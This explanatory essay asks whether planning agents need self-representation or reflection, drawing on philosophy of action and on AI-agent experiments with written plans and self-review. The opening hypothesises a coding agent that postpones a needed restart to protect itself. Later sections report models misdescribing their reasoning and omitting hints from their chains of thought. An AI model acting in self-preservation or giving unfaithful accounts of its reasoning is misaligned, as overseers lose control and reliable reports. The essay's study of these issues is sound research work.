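Suppose a coding agent has to update a company's servers. It plans to install the update, restart each server, and then check that the website works. If the agent is running on one of those servers, the restart may stop it before it can do the check. Even a detailed list of servers won't help unless the agent knows which one it is running on. An engineer could mark that server as off limits, but an agent that has to work this out unaided needs to represent itself.

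Giving an agent this knowledge can have side effects. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents that take their own vulnerability into account will act to protect themselves, even if their designers did not intend it. For example, the coding agent might postpone a necessary restart because it would interrupt its work.

An agent faces a different problem when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose two robots with the same software and matching sensor readings meet at a doorway that only one can use. If each expects the other to go first, both will wait. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent in this position should act as if its decision controls both machines. To reason that way, a robot would have to recognise that the other's choice comes from the same calculation as its own. But engineers could also avoid the deadlock without this recognition, by numbering the robots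 and having the lower-numbered one go first.

A planner can't assume that it will make the same choices after an upgrade. If engineers tell the robot at the river that the new software will avoid the 40-second street, it can treat that street as closed and take the tunnel. If they tell it only how the new software balances safety against speed, it has to work out what a robot with that software would choose.

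A robot planning for an upgrade to its own software does not have to think of the upgraded machine as itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of the environment. The robot could predict its upgraded self as it would predict a different machine about to take over the controls. If it has to design the upgrade, however, it needs a model of its present self, because it must work out how its current software makes decisions and what to change.

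## Must a planner examine its own thinking or motives?

A planner does not have to examine its own thinking or its motives. It needs some way to stop planning and act, but a fixed limit or a learned habit is enough. Philosophers who argue that agents must evaluate their motives are mostly explaining what it takes to govern oneself, but a planner can pursue a goal it has never questioned.

### Ryle's regress

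In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that an act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered how to do it. On this view, a chef must recite a recipe to himself before he can cook well. Ryle argued that this would make intelligent action impossible:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first thinks intelligently about how to do it.
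2. Thinking about how to act is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So the agent must first think about how to think about the act, and before that about how to do that thinking, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series, so nobody could ever act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false. Ryle applies the argument to planning. If a shrewd act needs a shrewd plan behind it, the plan must get its shrewdness from an earlier process of "planning to plan", which would need another before it. He also points out that witty people can seldom state the rules for making a good joke, and that people reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

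McAninch (2015) notes that Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, among other philosophers, have raised a similar regress about acting for reasons. In their 2012 argument, people deliberate voluntarily and for reasons, as when someone compares mortgages because a mistake would be expensive. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, that person would have had to deliberate about whether to compare mortgages. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and that deliberation is a valuable tool people use from time to time.

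The legend fails even if the considering happens too fast for anyone to notice, because each quick thought would still need another before it. Jerry Fodor, who held that minds work by applying internal rules, devoted much effort to Ryle's arguments in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*. He answered, roughly, that the rules eventually reduce to operations that a brain or computer performs because of how it is built. Julia Tanney argues that this answer fails. But even if it succeeds, those basic operations happen without prior reflection, so the legend is still false.

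A more modest claim is that every plan needs a check, but the check is not itself a plan and needs no check of its own. For example, a robot might run a fixed routine that looks for gaps in its reasoning, and the regress would end there. Ryle's argument does not refute this claim, which has to be tested against actual planners.

Another way to avoid the regress is to require only the capacity to reflect, since an unused capacity takes no time and starts no series of reflections. Ryle's account of skill sounds a little like this, since he says a careful person is "ready to detect and correct lapses". But Arpaly and Schroeder object even to explanations that rely on merely possible deliberation. If an act were reasonable because the agent could have deliberated well about it, something would still have to make that possible deliberation reasonable.

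Their objection is less damaging to someone who simply lists the capacity to reflect as an additional requirement for planners. But that person still needs a reason to include it. The readiness to correct lapses is not a good enough reason, because many lapses are in the work rather than in the thinking behind it. For example, a cook who tastes the soup and adds salt can correct the soup without assessing any reasoning.

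### When more thinking is worthwhile

A planner still has to stop thinking at some point. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea of calculating that point to the 1960s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general account by 1991 and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello. In its simplest form, which looks only one step ahead, the calculation is:

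value of a computation = expected value of the best choice afterwards − value of the best choice now − cost of the computation

Suppose a delivery robot knows that the main road takes 90 seconds. A back street takes either 60 or 140 seconds, with equal probability, and the robot can find out which by searching more of its map. The back street averages 100 seconds, so without the search the robot would take the main road. If it searches, it will take the back street half the time and the main road otherwise:

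0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 seconds

The search therefore cuts travel time by 15 seconds on average. If the robot has to stand still for 5 seconds while it searches, it saves 10 seconds overall. If the search takes 20 seconds, the robot loses 5. And if the back street took either 95 or 105 seconds, even a one-second search would be a waste, because the robot would take the main road whatever it found.

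The calculation becomes harder when one computation might make another worthwhile. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value, set here at zero. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option reduces the payoff by 0.2.

Without more thought, the agent should take the second option, which is worth 1 on average. Examining that option seems pointless, because even at 0.25 it would still look better than the others. The one-step calculation therefore gives examining it a value of −0.2, the penalty for looking. But if the option is worth only 0.25, examining the first option becomes a good idea. Including that possible second step raises the value of starting with the second option to about 0.01. Starting with the first option is better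 still, at 0.05.

Russell and Wefald's one-step rule misses such combinations, so it tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues proved that it never stops too late, because whenever the rule has an agent keep thinking, the best possible policy does too. Surprisingly, that policy can sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. For example, an agent running simulations of an uncertain option might get a success and then a failure, which leaves it as uncertain as before. If continuing was worthwhile the first time, it is worthwhile again, and an unlucky agent may repeat this many times.

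### How the regress returns, and how it stops

Deciding whether to think also takes time. If the robot needs 2 seconds to work out that the 5-second search is worthwhile, its expected gain falls from 10 seconds to 8. If it first spends another 2 seconds deciding whether to do that calculation, the gain falls to 6. Five levels of such decisions, at 2 seconds each, would use up the whole gain before the search began.

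Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none in many settings where the planner is already good, because it reaches the same solution with more computation. But a limited amount of metareasoning can do better than either.

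Russell and Subramanian's solution is to look for the program that would do best over all the situations an agent will face, given the speed of its hardware, rather than for the best deliberation on each occasion. The best available program may contain a crude rule about when to stop thinking, even one that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

A robot can learn such a rule the way it learns a habit. In the example with a 5-second search, searching saves 25 seconds when the back street is fast (90 − 60 − 5) and wastes 5 seconds when it is slow. The robot could store a value for searching at this kind of junction, starting at zero, and move it halfway toward each result. If the first search saves 25 seconds, the value rises to 12.5. If the second wastes 5 seconds, the value falls to 3.75, which is still positive, so the robot searches again next time. With smaller adjustments and many trips,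 the value would settle near the true average of 10 seconds. The robot never has to reason about whether to apply the rule, so it needs no further level of thought.

Some planners lack even a learned rule. Hay and colleagues note that older game-playing programs typically examined moves in a fixed order and to a limited depth. Such a program wastes effort on unpromising moves, but it still compares sequences of moves and picks the most promising. It plans without metareasoning or any check on whether it reasoned well. This kind of case refutes both the claim that planning requires metareasoning and the modest claim about checks.

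### A network that learned when to look ahead

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a network to choose between acting and thinking. The network moved around a four-by-four maze whose walls and hidden goal changed every 20 seconds. Each time it reached the goal, it collected a reward and reappeared at a random square. Instead of making a move, it could use its learned model of the maze to simulate a route of up to eight moves. It then received the simulated route, and a prediction of whether that route reached the goal, as extra input for its next decision.

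A real move took 400 milliseconds and a simulation took 120, so a simulation was worthwhile if it saved more than 0.3 of a move on average. The researchers gave the network the ability to simulate but no instructions about when to use it.

After training on eight million episodes, the network chose to simulate about 30 per cent of the time. It did so more often when it was far from the goal and at the start of each trip. Ninety-four people who did the task also took longer to think in these situations, though the correlation across individual decisions was weak, at about 0.19.

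After simulating a route, the network became more likely to take its first step if the route reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't. The network collected fewer rewards when the researchers banned simulations. It also did worse when they kept the number of simulations the same but shuffled their timing. Choosing when to simulate therefore made its planning more effective, but the network could still simulate routes and use the results without controlling the timing.

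Whether the network was metareasoning depends on what counts as reasoning. It chose whether to think longer in the same way it chose whether to go left or right, with no separate procedure for calculating the value of a simulation. So either metareasoning can be a trained response, or a planner can manage its own thinking well without it. In both cases, the network did not need a further step to decide whether to consider simulating.

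### Bratman's theory of plans

Michael Bratman gives habit a similar role in human planning. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people make plans instead of deciding everything at the last moment. One reason is that deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they need to act. The other is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities.

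For Bratman, an intention about the future is a commitment that usually belongs to a larger, partial plan. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to get to the airport. Three norms apply:

- Consistency: his plans must fit with one another and with his beliefs. He is meeting a friend on Sunday afternoon, so he cannot take the afternoon limousine.
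- Means-end coherence: he must fill in the plan in time for it to work, for example by deciding between a taxi and a bus.
- Stability: he should not keep reopening the question of whether to fly on Sunday.

The plan gives him a specific problem, how to reach the airport, and rules out some of the solutions before he compares them.

If plans are meant to be stable, when should an agent reconsider them? Suppose someone arrives at a theatre and finds that tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering might lead to a better evening, but it takes time and may upset other plans. As with the robot's search, it is worthwhile only if the benefit of changing the plan outweighs the time and disruption.

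In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman distinguished reflective reconsideration, in which a person thinks about whether to reopen a decision, from nonreflective reconsideration, in which they reopen it or leave it alone without asking that question. The 1992 paper holds that most cases are nonreflective and depend on habits, such as noticing certain problems and ignoring others. Bratman writes that someone who regularly deliberated about whether to reconsider would get "hopelessly tangled up". A person who relies on habits can still be acting reasonably if those habits work well enough over the long run.

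People who build artificial planners face the same problem. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, discusses a design based on Bratman's theory, in which the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless something triggers a second look. The trigger has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, someone with tickets to a Broadway musical might learn that a favourite artist is performing near home on the same night. The artist's name alone is reason enough to reconsider, though the person may still prefer the musical on reflection.

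Cariani rejects the view that reconsideration is a kind of metareasoning. Even someone who accepts that view could agree that what triggers reconsideration may be very simple. A planner can therefore have commitments, and give them up sensibly, without examining how it thinks.

### Three features of human agency

Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) lists three core features of adult human agency. People reflect on their motivation, form plans and policies that organise what they do over time, and see themselves as agents who persist over time and who begin and later complete their projects.

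Bratman lists these features separately because he wants to explain what each one is and how they are related. If reflectiveness were simply part of planning, there would be no relation to explain. The list alone does not prove that an agent could have one feature without the others, since distinct features may always occur together. But he contrasts all three with merely having purposes, so he evidently thinks an agent can have purposes without these features.

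Bratman's 1992 paper deals more directly with planners that do not reflect. Bratman holds that good habits justify sticking to a plan only when the person has not deliberated about it. Someone who deliberates and sees that another course would be better, but sticks to the plan because the habit usually works, seems to be worshipping a rule. Bratman conjectures that this restriction, which suits "reflective, planning agents like us", may be unnecessary in a design for an artificial planner. The conjecture makes sense only if a planner need not be reflective.

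His later work also uses plans to explain self-government. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) describes it as guidance by a coherent practical standpoint, which includes plans and general policies. Some of these policies set how much weight to give different considerations, such as giving none to a desire for revenge. If self-government consists partly of plans and policies, it would be circular to say that a person must already govern themselves to have a plan.

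The planners Bratman describes may need slightly more self-representation than a robot that only searches a map. He says that a person's plans for today normally refer, at least implicitly, to that person's earlier and later plans. A coding agent's work log, which records commitments without evaluating them, could meet part of this requirement.

### Does intention come before planning?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract with redacted authors, uses reinforcement learning to dispute Bratman's view that people settle on an end before they plan the means. It argues that simulating what actions would lead to is a form of deliberation, so planning cannot wait until deliberation is over. Its evidence includes experiments such as the two-step task.

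The abstract extends the point to small movements. Deciding whether to get a drink and deciding how to move an arm toward the glass both involve choosing among actions, and a simulation can include both by treating groups of small movements as single options.

The criticism is persuasive for many decisions. Few people decide to visit a distant friend before finding out whether they can afford the trip. But Bratman could reply in several ways.

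He could say that the abstract makes his theory look simpler than it is. In the San Francisco example, the intention to fly on Sunday settles one question but raises another, so he has to keep deliberating about travel after he forms the intention. He may also have considered the cost of taxis before choosing the flight. His main point is that he no longer has to treat staying until Monday as an open option.

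He could also point out that no real agent can simulate everything. Suppose a task has six steps with ten possible actions at each. Comparing every sequence means examining a million. An agent that commits to the first three steps before planning the other three examines 1,000 sequences each time, or 2,000 in total. It may miss the best sequence, but it may also be the only agent that finishes in time. Grouping small movements into options works similarly. Someone can choose to get a drink without simulating every possible elbow angle and settle those details on the way to the glass, which looks a lot like filling in a partial plan.

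The abstract's defenders could answer that commitment is then just a way to reduce computation, which a good theory of reinforcement learning can include. Bratman might accept much of this, since he thinks people need plans partly because their time is limited. They would still disagree about whether commitments influence people in a way that simulated values do not. To test this, an experimenter could let people choose a plan, then offer a slightly better alternative. Someone who simply recalculates should switch if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of switching, while someone with a stable intention may not consider the alternative at all.

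Neither account requires reflection. The simulating agent compares outcomes, and the committed agent keeps to its plan by habit. The accounts differ on the order in which an agent settles its ends and means, but an agent can settle both without asking whether its ends are worth having.

### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting a particular desire to determine what one does. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug and also wants to give it up, and he wants to act on the second desire. A wanton may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt counts small children and all nonhuman animals as wantons.

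Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason well and deliberate about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict could remember when the dealer is in, work out which bus to catch, and set aside the money. He never evaluates his motives, but he plans in the full sense. Frankfurt's argument is therefore about what makes someone a person with a will of their own, and his main example of someone who lacks such a will can still plan.

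A wanton whose desires kept changing in strength would have trouble planning over long periods. If his desire for the drug is stronger on Monday and his desire to quit is stronger on Tuesday, Tuesday's plans will undo Monday's. A wanton with steady desires, or a robot with a single fixed goal, would not have this problem. Even the changeable wanton could make longer plans if he had Bratman's habit of not reopening decisions, and he could have that habit without caring which of his desires it favoured.

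Philosophers also dispute whether Frankfurt's distinction explains self-government. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* summarises Gary Watson's objection that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict does not explain why it, rather than the others, represents what the person really wants. Bratman answers that policies about what to count as a reason have a better claim to represent the person, because they help to hold that person's life together over time. He also says that a person who can step back and reflect need not always do so, even when acting autonomously. If he is right, constant reflection is unnecessary even for self-government, which is more demanding than planning.

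### Korsgaard on endorsing one's reasons

Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that self-conscious beings are aware of their desires and can ask whether to act on them. Once someone asks, the strength of the desire cannot answer the question, because the person wants to know whether it is a reason. They have to endorse acting on it or refuse. Her argument can be set out like this:

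1. A self-conscious agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives a reason to act.
2. An agent that asks this needs a reason, and the desire alone does not supply one.
3. The agent finds a reason only by endorsing the desire in light of some principle it accepts.
4. Therefore, a self-conscious agent must reflectively endorse the desires on which it acts.

McAninch explains the appeal of requiring agents to recognise their reasons as reasons. People are answerable for what they do only if they take an active part in it, and this recognition seems to guarantee that they do. Arpaly and Schroeder's regress applies to this requirement. If endorsing a reason is a further act, and acts require endorsed reasons, the agent also needs a reason for the endorsement, and so on. Korsgaard's defenders can avoid the regress by treating the endorsement as part of the original act. For example,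 someone who keeps a promise because it is a promise already shows what they take to be a reason.

Even if the argument succeeds, its first premise limits it to self-conscious agents. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard accepts that other animals also act, guided by instincts as people are by principles. Neither a squirrel that imagines two jumps and takes the safer one nor a delivery robot would be a counterexample to her view.

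Korsgaard makes another argument, closer to planning, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She argues that a person has a reason to take the means to an end only if they have committed themselves to the end and regard it as worth pursuing. Without that, someone who wants to be fit but never exercises has made no mistake and has simply acted on a stronger desire. This suggests that planning well might depend on endorsing one's ends.

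But the argument is about why it is a mistake to ignore the means, and a system can work out the means and take them without knowing why ignoring them would be a mistake. If a delivery robot doesn't charge its battery before a long trip, its plan will fail whether or not the robot had a reason to care about the delivery. Its engineers can explain the failure by pointing to the calculation it got wrong.

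People who follow orders are a harder case for Korsgaard because they are self-conscious. Millgram's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes a battalion commander whose superiors direct him but still expect him to plan consistently. If he forgets to arrange fuel for his vehicles, he makes the same kind of mistake as someone who forgets to buy petrol for a holiday. Millgram uses the example against Bratman, who explains why people should stick to their plans by appealing to the value of self-governance. The example is also evidence against the idea that planners must endorse their final ends.

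Korsgaard could reply that the commander has endorsed something, perhaps his duty to obey. That may be true, and we may be able to hold him responsible for the attack only if it is. But he could still have worked out how much fuel the vehicles needed without asking himself that morning whether he should be a soldier.

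## Do written plans and self-review make AI agents plan better?

Written plans can help a language model agent, especially one that has learned to use them and does not rewrite them at every step. Self-review helps less reliably unless something outside the model, such as a failed test, shows that the work is wrong. Most of the evidence concerns verbal reasoning, and some also concerns metareasoning.

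### How agents came to write thoughts and reflections

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined reasoning and acting by treating a written thought as one more kind of action. If A is the set of things an agent can do in its environment and L is the set of things it can write, a ReAct agent chooses from both:

available actions = A ∪ L

An ordinary action such as "open drawer 1" can change the environment and returns an observation, while a thought changes only the text that the model reads before its next choice. For example, the agent might write that lamps are usually on desks, and then go to a desk.

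The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a Google model called PaLM. One agent saw example games that included thoughts, and another saw the same examples with the thoughts removed. With the best set of examples for each, the agent with thoughts completed 71 per cent of 134 games and the other completed 45 per cent. In a simulated online shop, the agent with thoughts succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The kind of thought also mattered. When the agent's thoughts only restated its situation and what remained to be done, it completed 53 per cent of the household games.

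*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It attributes ReAct's performance mainly to how closely the example games resemble the one the agent must play, and reports that changes as small as using synonyms can disrupt it. Neither placing thoughts between actions nor the content of those thoughts explained the performance. If this is right, the thoughts may have helped the agent follow an example more than work out a plan.

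In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had agents write notes on their failed attempts and read the latest ones before trying again. The evaluator that decides when an attempt has failed can be very simple. In ALFWorld, one version stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held the lamp, then looked for a lamp elsewhere and failed. It wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should find the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded. With up to 12 attempts per game, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. An agent that could retry but wrote no notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result.

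*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) uses "reflection" to mean something closer to summarising experience than to criticising one's own work. In the study, ChatGPT controlled 25 characters in a simulated town, and the software recorded what each character saw and did. Two or three times a day, the model drew general conclusions from a character's recent memories, for example that a student named Klaus was dedicated to his research. The software stored these conclusions with the character's observations and plans.

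After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters while blocking access to parts of their memory. One hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings.

| What the character could use | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
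| None of these | 21.21 |
| A person answering in the character's place | 22.95 |

Removing reflections lowered the rating by 3.01, and removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.24. The researchers never removed plans alone, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. All the characters had also run on the full system for the two days, and lost access to their memories only during the interview.

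Believability is also a poor measure of planning. A Valentine's Day party in the town tested planning more directly. Of the 12 characters invited, five came and three said they had conflicting commitments. The other four said they were interested but never made a plan to go, even though they had access to reflections throughout.

Developers still use these designs. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion. But the original experiments used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

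### The argument that AI needs reflection

In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) argue that AI systems lack a kind of reflection that people rely on when they do the same work. An adult playing chess with a child plans moves but also considers what the child understands, and may choose a different line of play to show the child more of the game. Amazon's recruiting tool learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender. Unlike a human recruiter, the tool had no way to consider whether those decisions were fair.

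Both examples are more about evaluating motives than about planning. An adult who thinks only about winning can still plan the game very well. Lewis and Sarkadi distinguish reflection from deliberation, and accept that older agent designs based on beliefs, desires and intentions can deliberate without reflecting in their richer sense. Elsewhere they use "reflection" more broadly, to include Dennett's Popperian creatures testing actions in their heads. Every planner reflects in this broader sense, but only because it includes looking ahead.

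Reflection might not have fixed the recruiting tool either. A review of its choices against the same hiring records might have found nothing wrong. To find errors, a review needs a standard that the original work does not already meet, and experiments on self-correction show how important such a standard is.

### Self-review with and without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered questions, reviewed their answers and then answered again. In one version, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

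| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without the key | After review with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When the software uses the answer key, the models can change only their wrong answers, so their scores cannot fall, and even guessing again would raise them. Without the key, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

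They also separated the effect of criticism from that of extra computation. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 per cent of the school mathematics problems when it answered once, and 83.0 per cent when several copies of it debated, using nine responses in total. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, without any criticism, raised the figure to 88.2 per cent.

Some apparent gains from self-review came from better instructions. In one writing task, earlier researchers had given the model fuller instructions for reviewing its draft than for writing it. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first request, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

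Shinn and colleagues tested the parts of Reflexion separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. Across four conditions, GPT-4 wrote and ran its own tests, wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, did both, or did neither.

| Runs tests | Writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests to show that a program already worked, the model kept editing it and sometimes broke it. With tests but no reflection, the tests identified faulty programs, but the model did not fix them. Tests and reflection seem to have worked only in combination, though each difference in the table is just four problems and could be chance.

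The model wrote these tests, but running them gave it outside feedback by showing what the program actually did. The usefulness of this feedback depends on the quality of the tests. On a set of Python problems called MBPP, about 16 per cent of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered the score from 80 to 77 per cent. On HumanEval, 1.4 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80 to 91 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a baseline of 67 per cent, which makes this gain look more than twice as large.

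On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that an agent that reread its last attempt and wrote a reflection on it answered 8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than one that only reread the attempt. This is the best evidence here that a written lesson can help more than a record of what happened, but the agent also knew from the answer key when it had failed. In a simulated online shop, the agent's notes were unhelpful, and the researchers stopped after four attempts because it was not improving.

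### Do newer models correct themselves?

Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, in which the models often check their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They counted everything a model wrote after its first candidate answer as reflection.

More than 90 per cent of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

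Checking can be worthwhile even when it usually confirms the answer, as when a pilot runs through a checklist and finds nothing wrong. But the models allocated their checking badly, reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones. The study's definition of reflection also excludes checking before the first answer, such as noticing a slip halfway through a calculation. The study therefore shows that these models seldom benefit from reconsidering a finished answer, but they may still correct themselves before reaching one.

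Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions that stopped after the first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the solutions with the most reflection scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on solutions with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra passages showed the models several ways to reach a solution. Reflection may therefore be more useful as training data than as a way for models to correct mistakes while answering.

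A model may also be able to find errors it left in its own work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions in which models took plainly illogical shortcuts without admitting it. When researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate conversation, it identified an illogical step in all 13 that contained a confirmed error. According to the paper, this suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also found fault with 40 solutions that had no confirmed error, so it may simply have been quick to criticise. A reviewer like that would catch many mistakes but also prompt many unnecessary changes.

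### How often should an agent write a plan?

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested written plans in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta instructions about when to plan but no extra training. They trained a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, first on example games and then by reinforcement learning.

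| Model | When it writes a plan | Score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Larger, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Larger, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Smaller, trained without plans | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Smaller, trained with plans | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the larger model, planning every four steps raised the score by about 10 per cent. Planning at every step took almost 70 times as many tokens as never planning and brought almost no benefit. In a second game, which involved finding a way through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often. It seems to have kept revising its plans, which fits Bratman's view that plans are useful partly because people do not keep reconsidering them.

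The smaller model benefited more, but only after it had seen example games with written plans. When trained by reinforcement learning without those examples, an agent that could write plans scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 scored by an agent that could not. Apparently, an agent has to learn how to use a plan before writing one helps. The trained agent also learned when to write a new plan without calculating whether doing so was worthwhile, much as the maze network learned when to simulate a route.

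In another experiment, Paglieri and colleagues penalised the trained agent for every token of its plans. The agent wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had begun to plan internally. Or it might have learned good habits that made planning less necessary. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look for plans in its activations, as they did with the Sokoban network.

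Another test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its usual reasoning turned off. In the hidden network, the model did best when it wrote no plan or about one at the start. In Crafter, planning at every step made it perform noticeably worse, partly because it mixed up the plan marker with its usual reasoning markers.

These tests used small games and older models. No comparable test seems to exist yet for the leading agents of 2026 on tasks that take a person a day or more. Estimates of no-CoT time horizons cover recent models, but they are based on single questions rather than long tasks in which an agent acts and sees the results.

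### Does the written plan guide the agent?

Written plans can direct what an agent does, but an agent might also write a sensible plan and then act for other reasons. One way to check is to change the plan and see whether the actions change. Paglieri and colleagues had people write plans for the trained Crafter agent, such as "Go east and look for iron." By following these plans, the agent eventually mined a diamond, which it had never done on its own.

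The agent did not always follow its own plans. Another language model judged that it completed 20 per cent of them within 15 steps and abandoned another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as a monster arriving. It did neither with the remaining 39 per cent. In one game, the agent planned to make an iron pickaxe and noted that it would need a furnace. It collected the iron, then tried to make the pickaxe without checking that it had access to a furnace.

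For reasoning models, whether the written reasoning matters depends on the task. Xu and colleagues asked models whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than guessing, so the written count was evidently part of the calculation.

On easier questions, probes could sometimes detect a rough answer early, and Xu and colleagues used this signal to skip unnecessary reasoning. If a probe was already confident after five tokens, they stopped the chain of thought and had the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2 per cent of the common-sense questions, 12.4 per cent of the general knowledge questions and none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, so the skipped reasoning would have added very little.

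On almost every task, however, the early signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to respond without a chain of thought, so it was closer to a rough guess than a complete hidden solution.

Models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the "rabbit" couplet, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. It wrote this explanation after giving the answer, so the explanation cannot have guided the calculation.

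Reasoning that comes before the answer can also omit something that influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer of an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the final response did not. In 11.8 per cent, neither did. Overall, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint much more often than the response did, but still omitted it in about one case in eight.

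Written reasoning may also fail to correct an existing mistake. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources, with their reasoning switched on and off. In both conditions, the models' judgements depended on whether a source's methods seemed sound, but not on whether its statistics were possible. More reasoning does not always improve judgement about people either. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did better than similar models without reasoning on one test of understanding other people's mental states, but did worse in every comparison on another.

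These findings are compatible because a chain of thought can serve more than one purpose. It can act as working memory for a long calculation, or it may only justify an answer the model has already reached. One solution can include both, as when a model counts digits to find the answer and then writes a paragraph confirming it. Even text that is part of the calculation may not mention everything that influenced the result.

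A coding agent's list of steps may help it remember to run the tests without showing why it chose to edit one file rather than another. Researchers could find out how much the agent relies on the list by deleting "run the tests" and seeing whether it still runs them.
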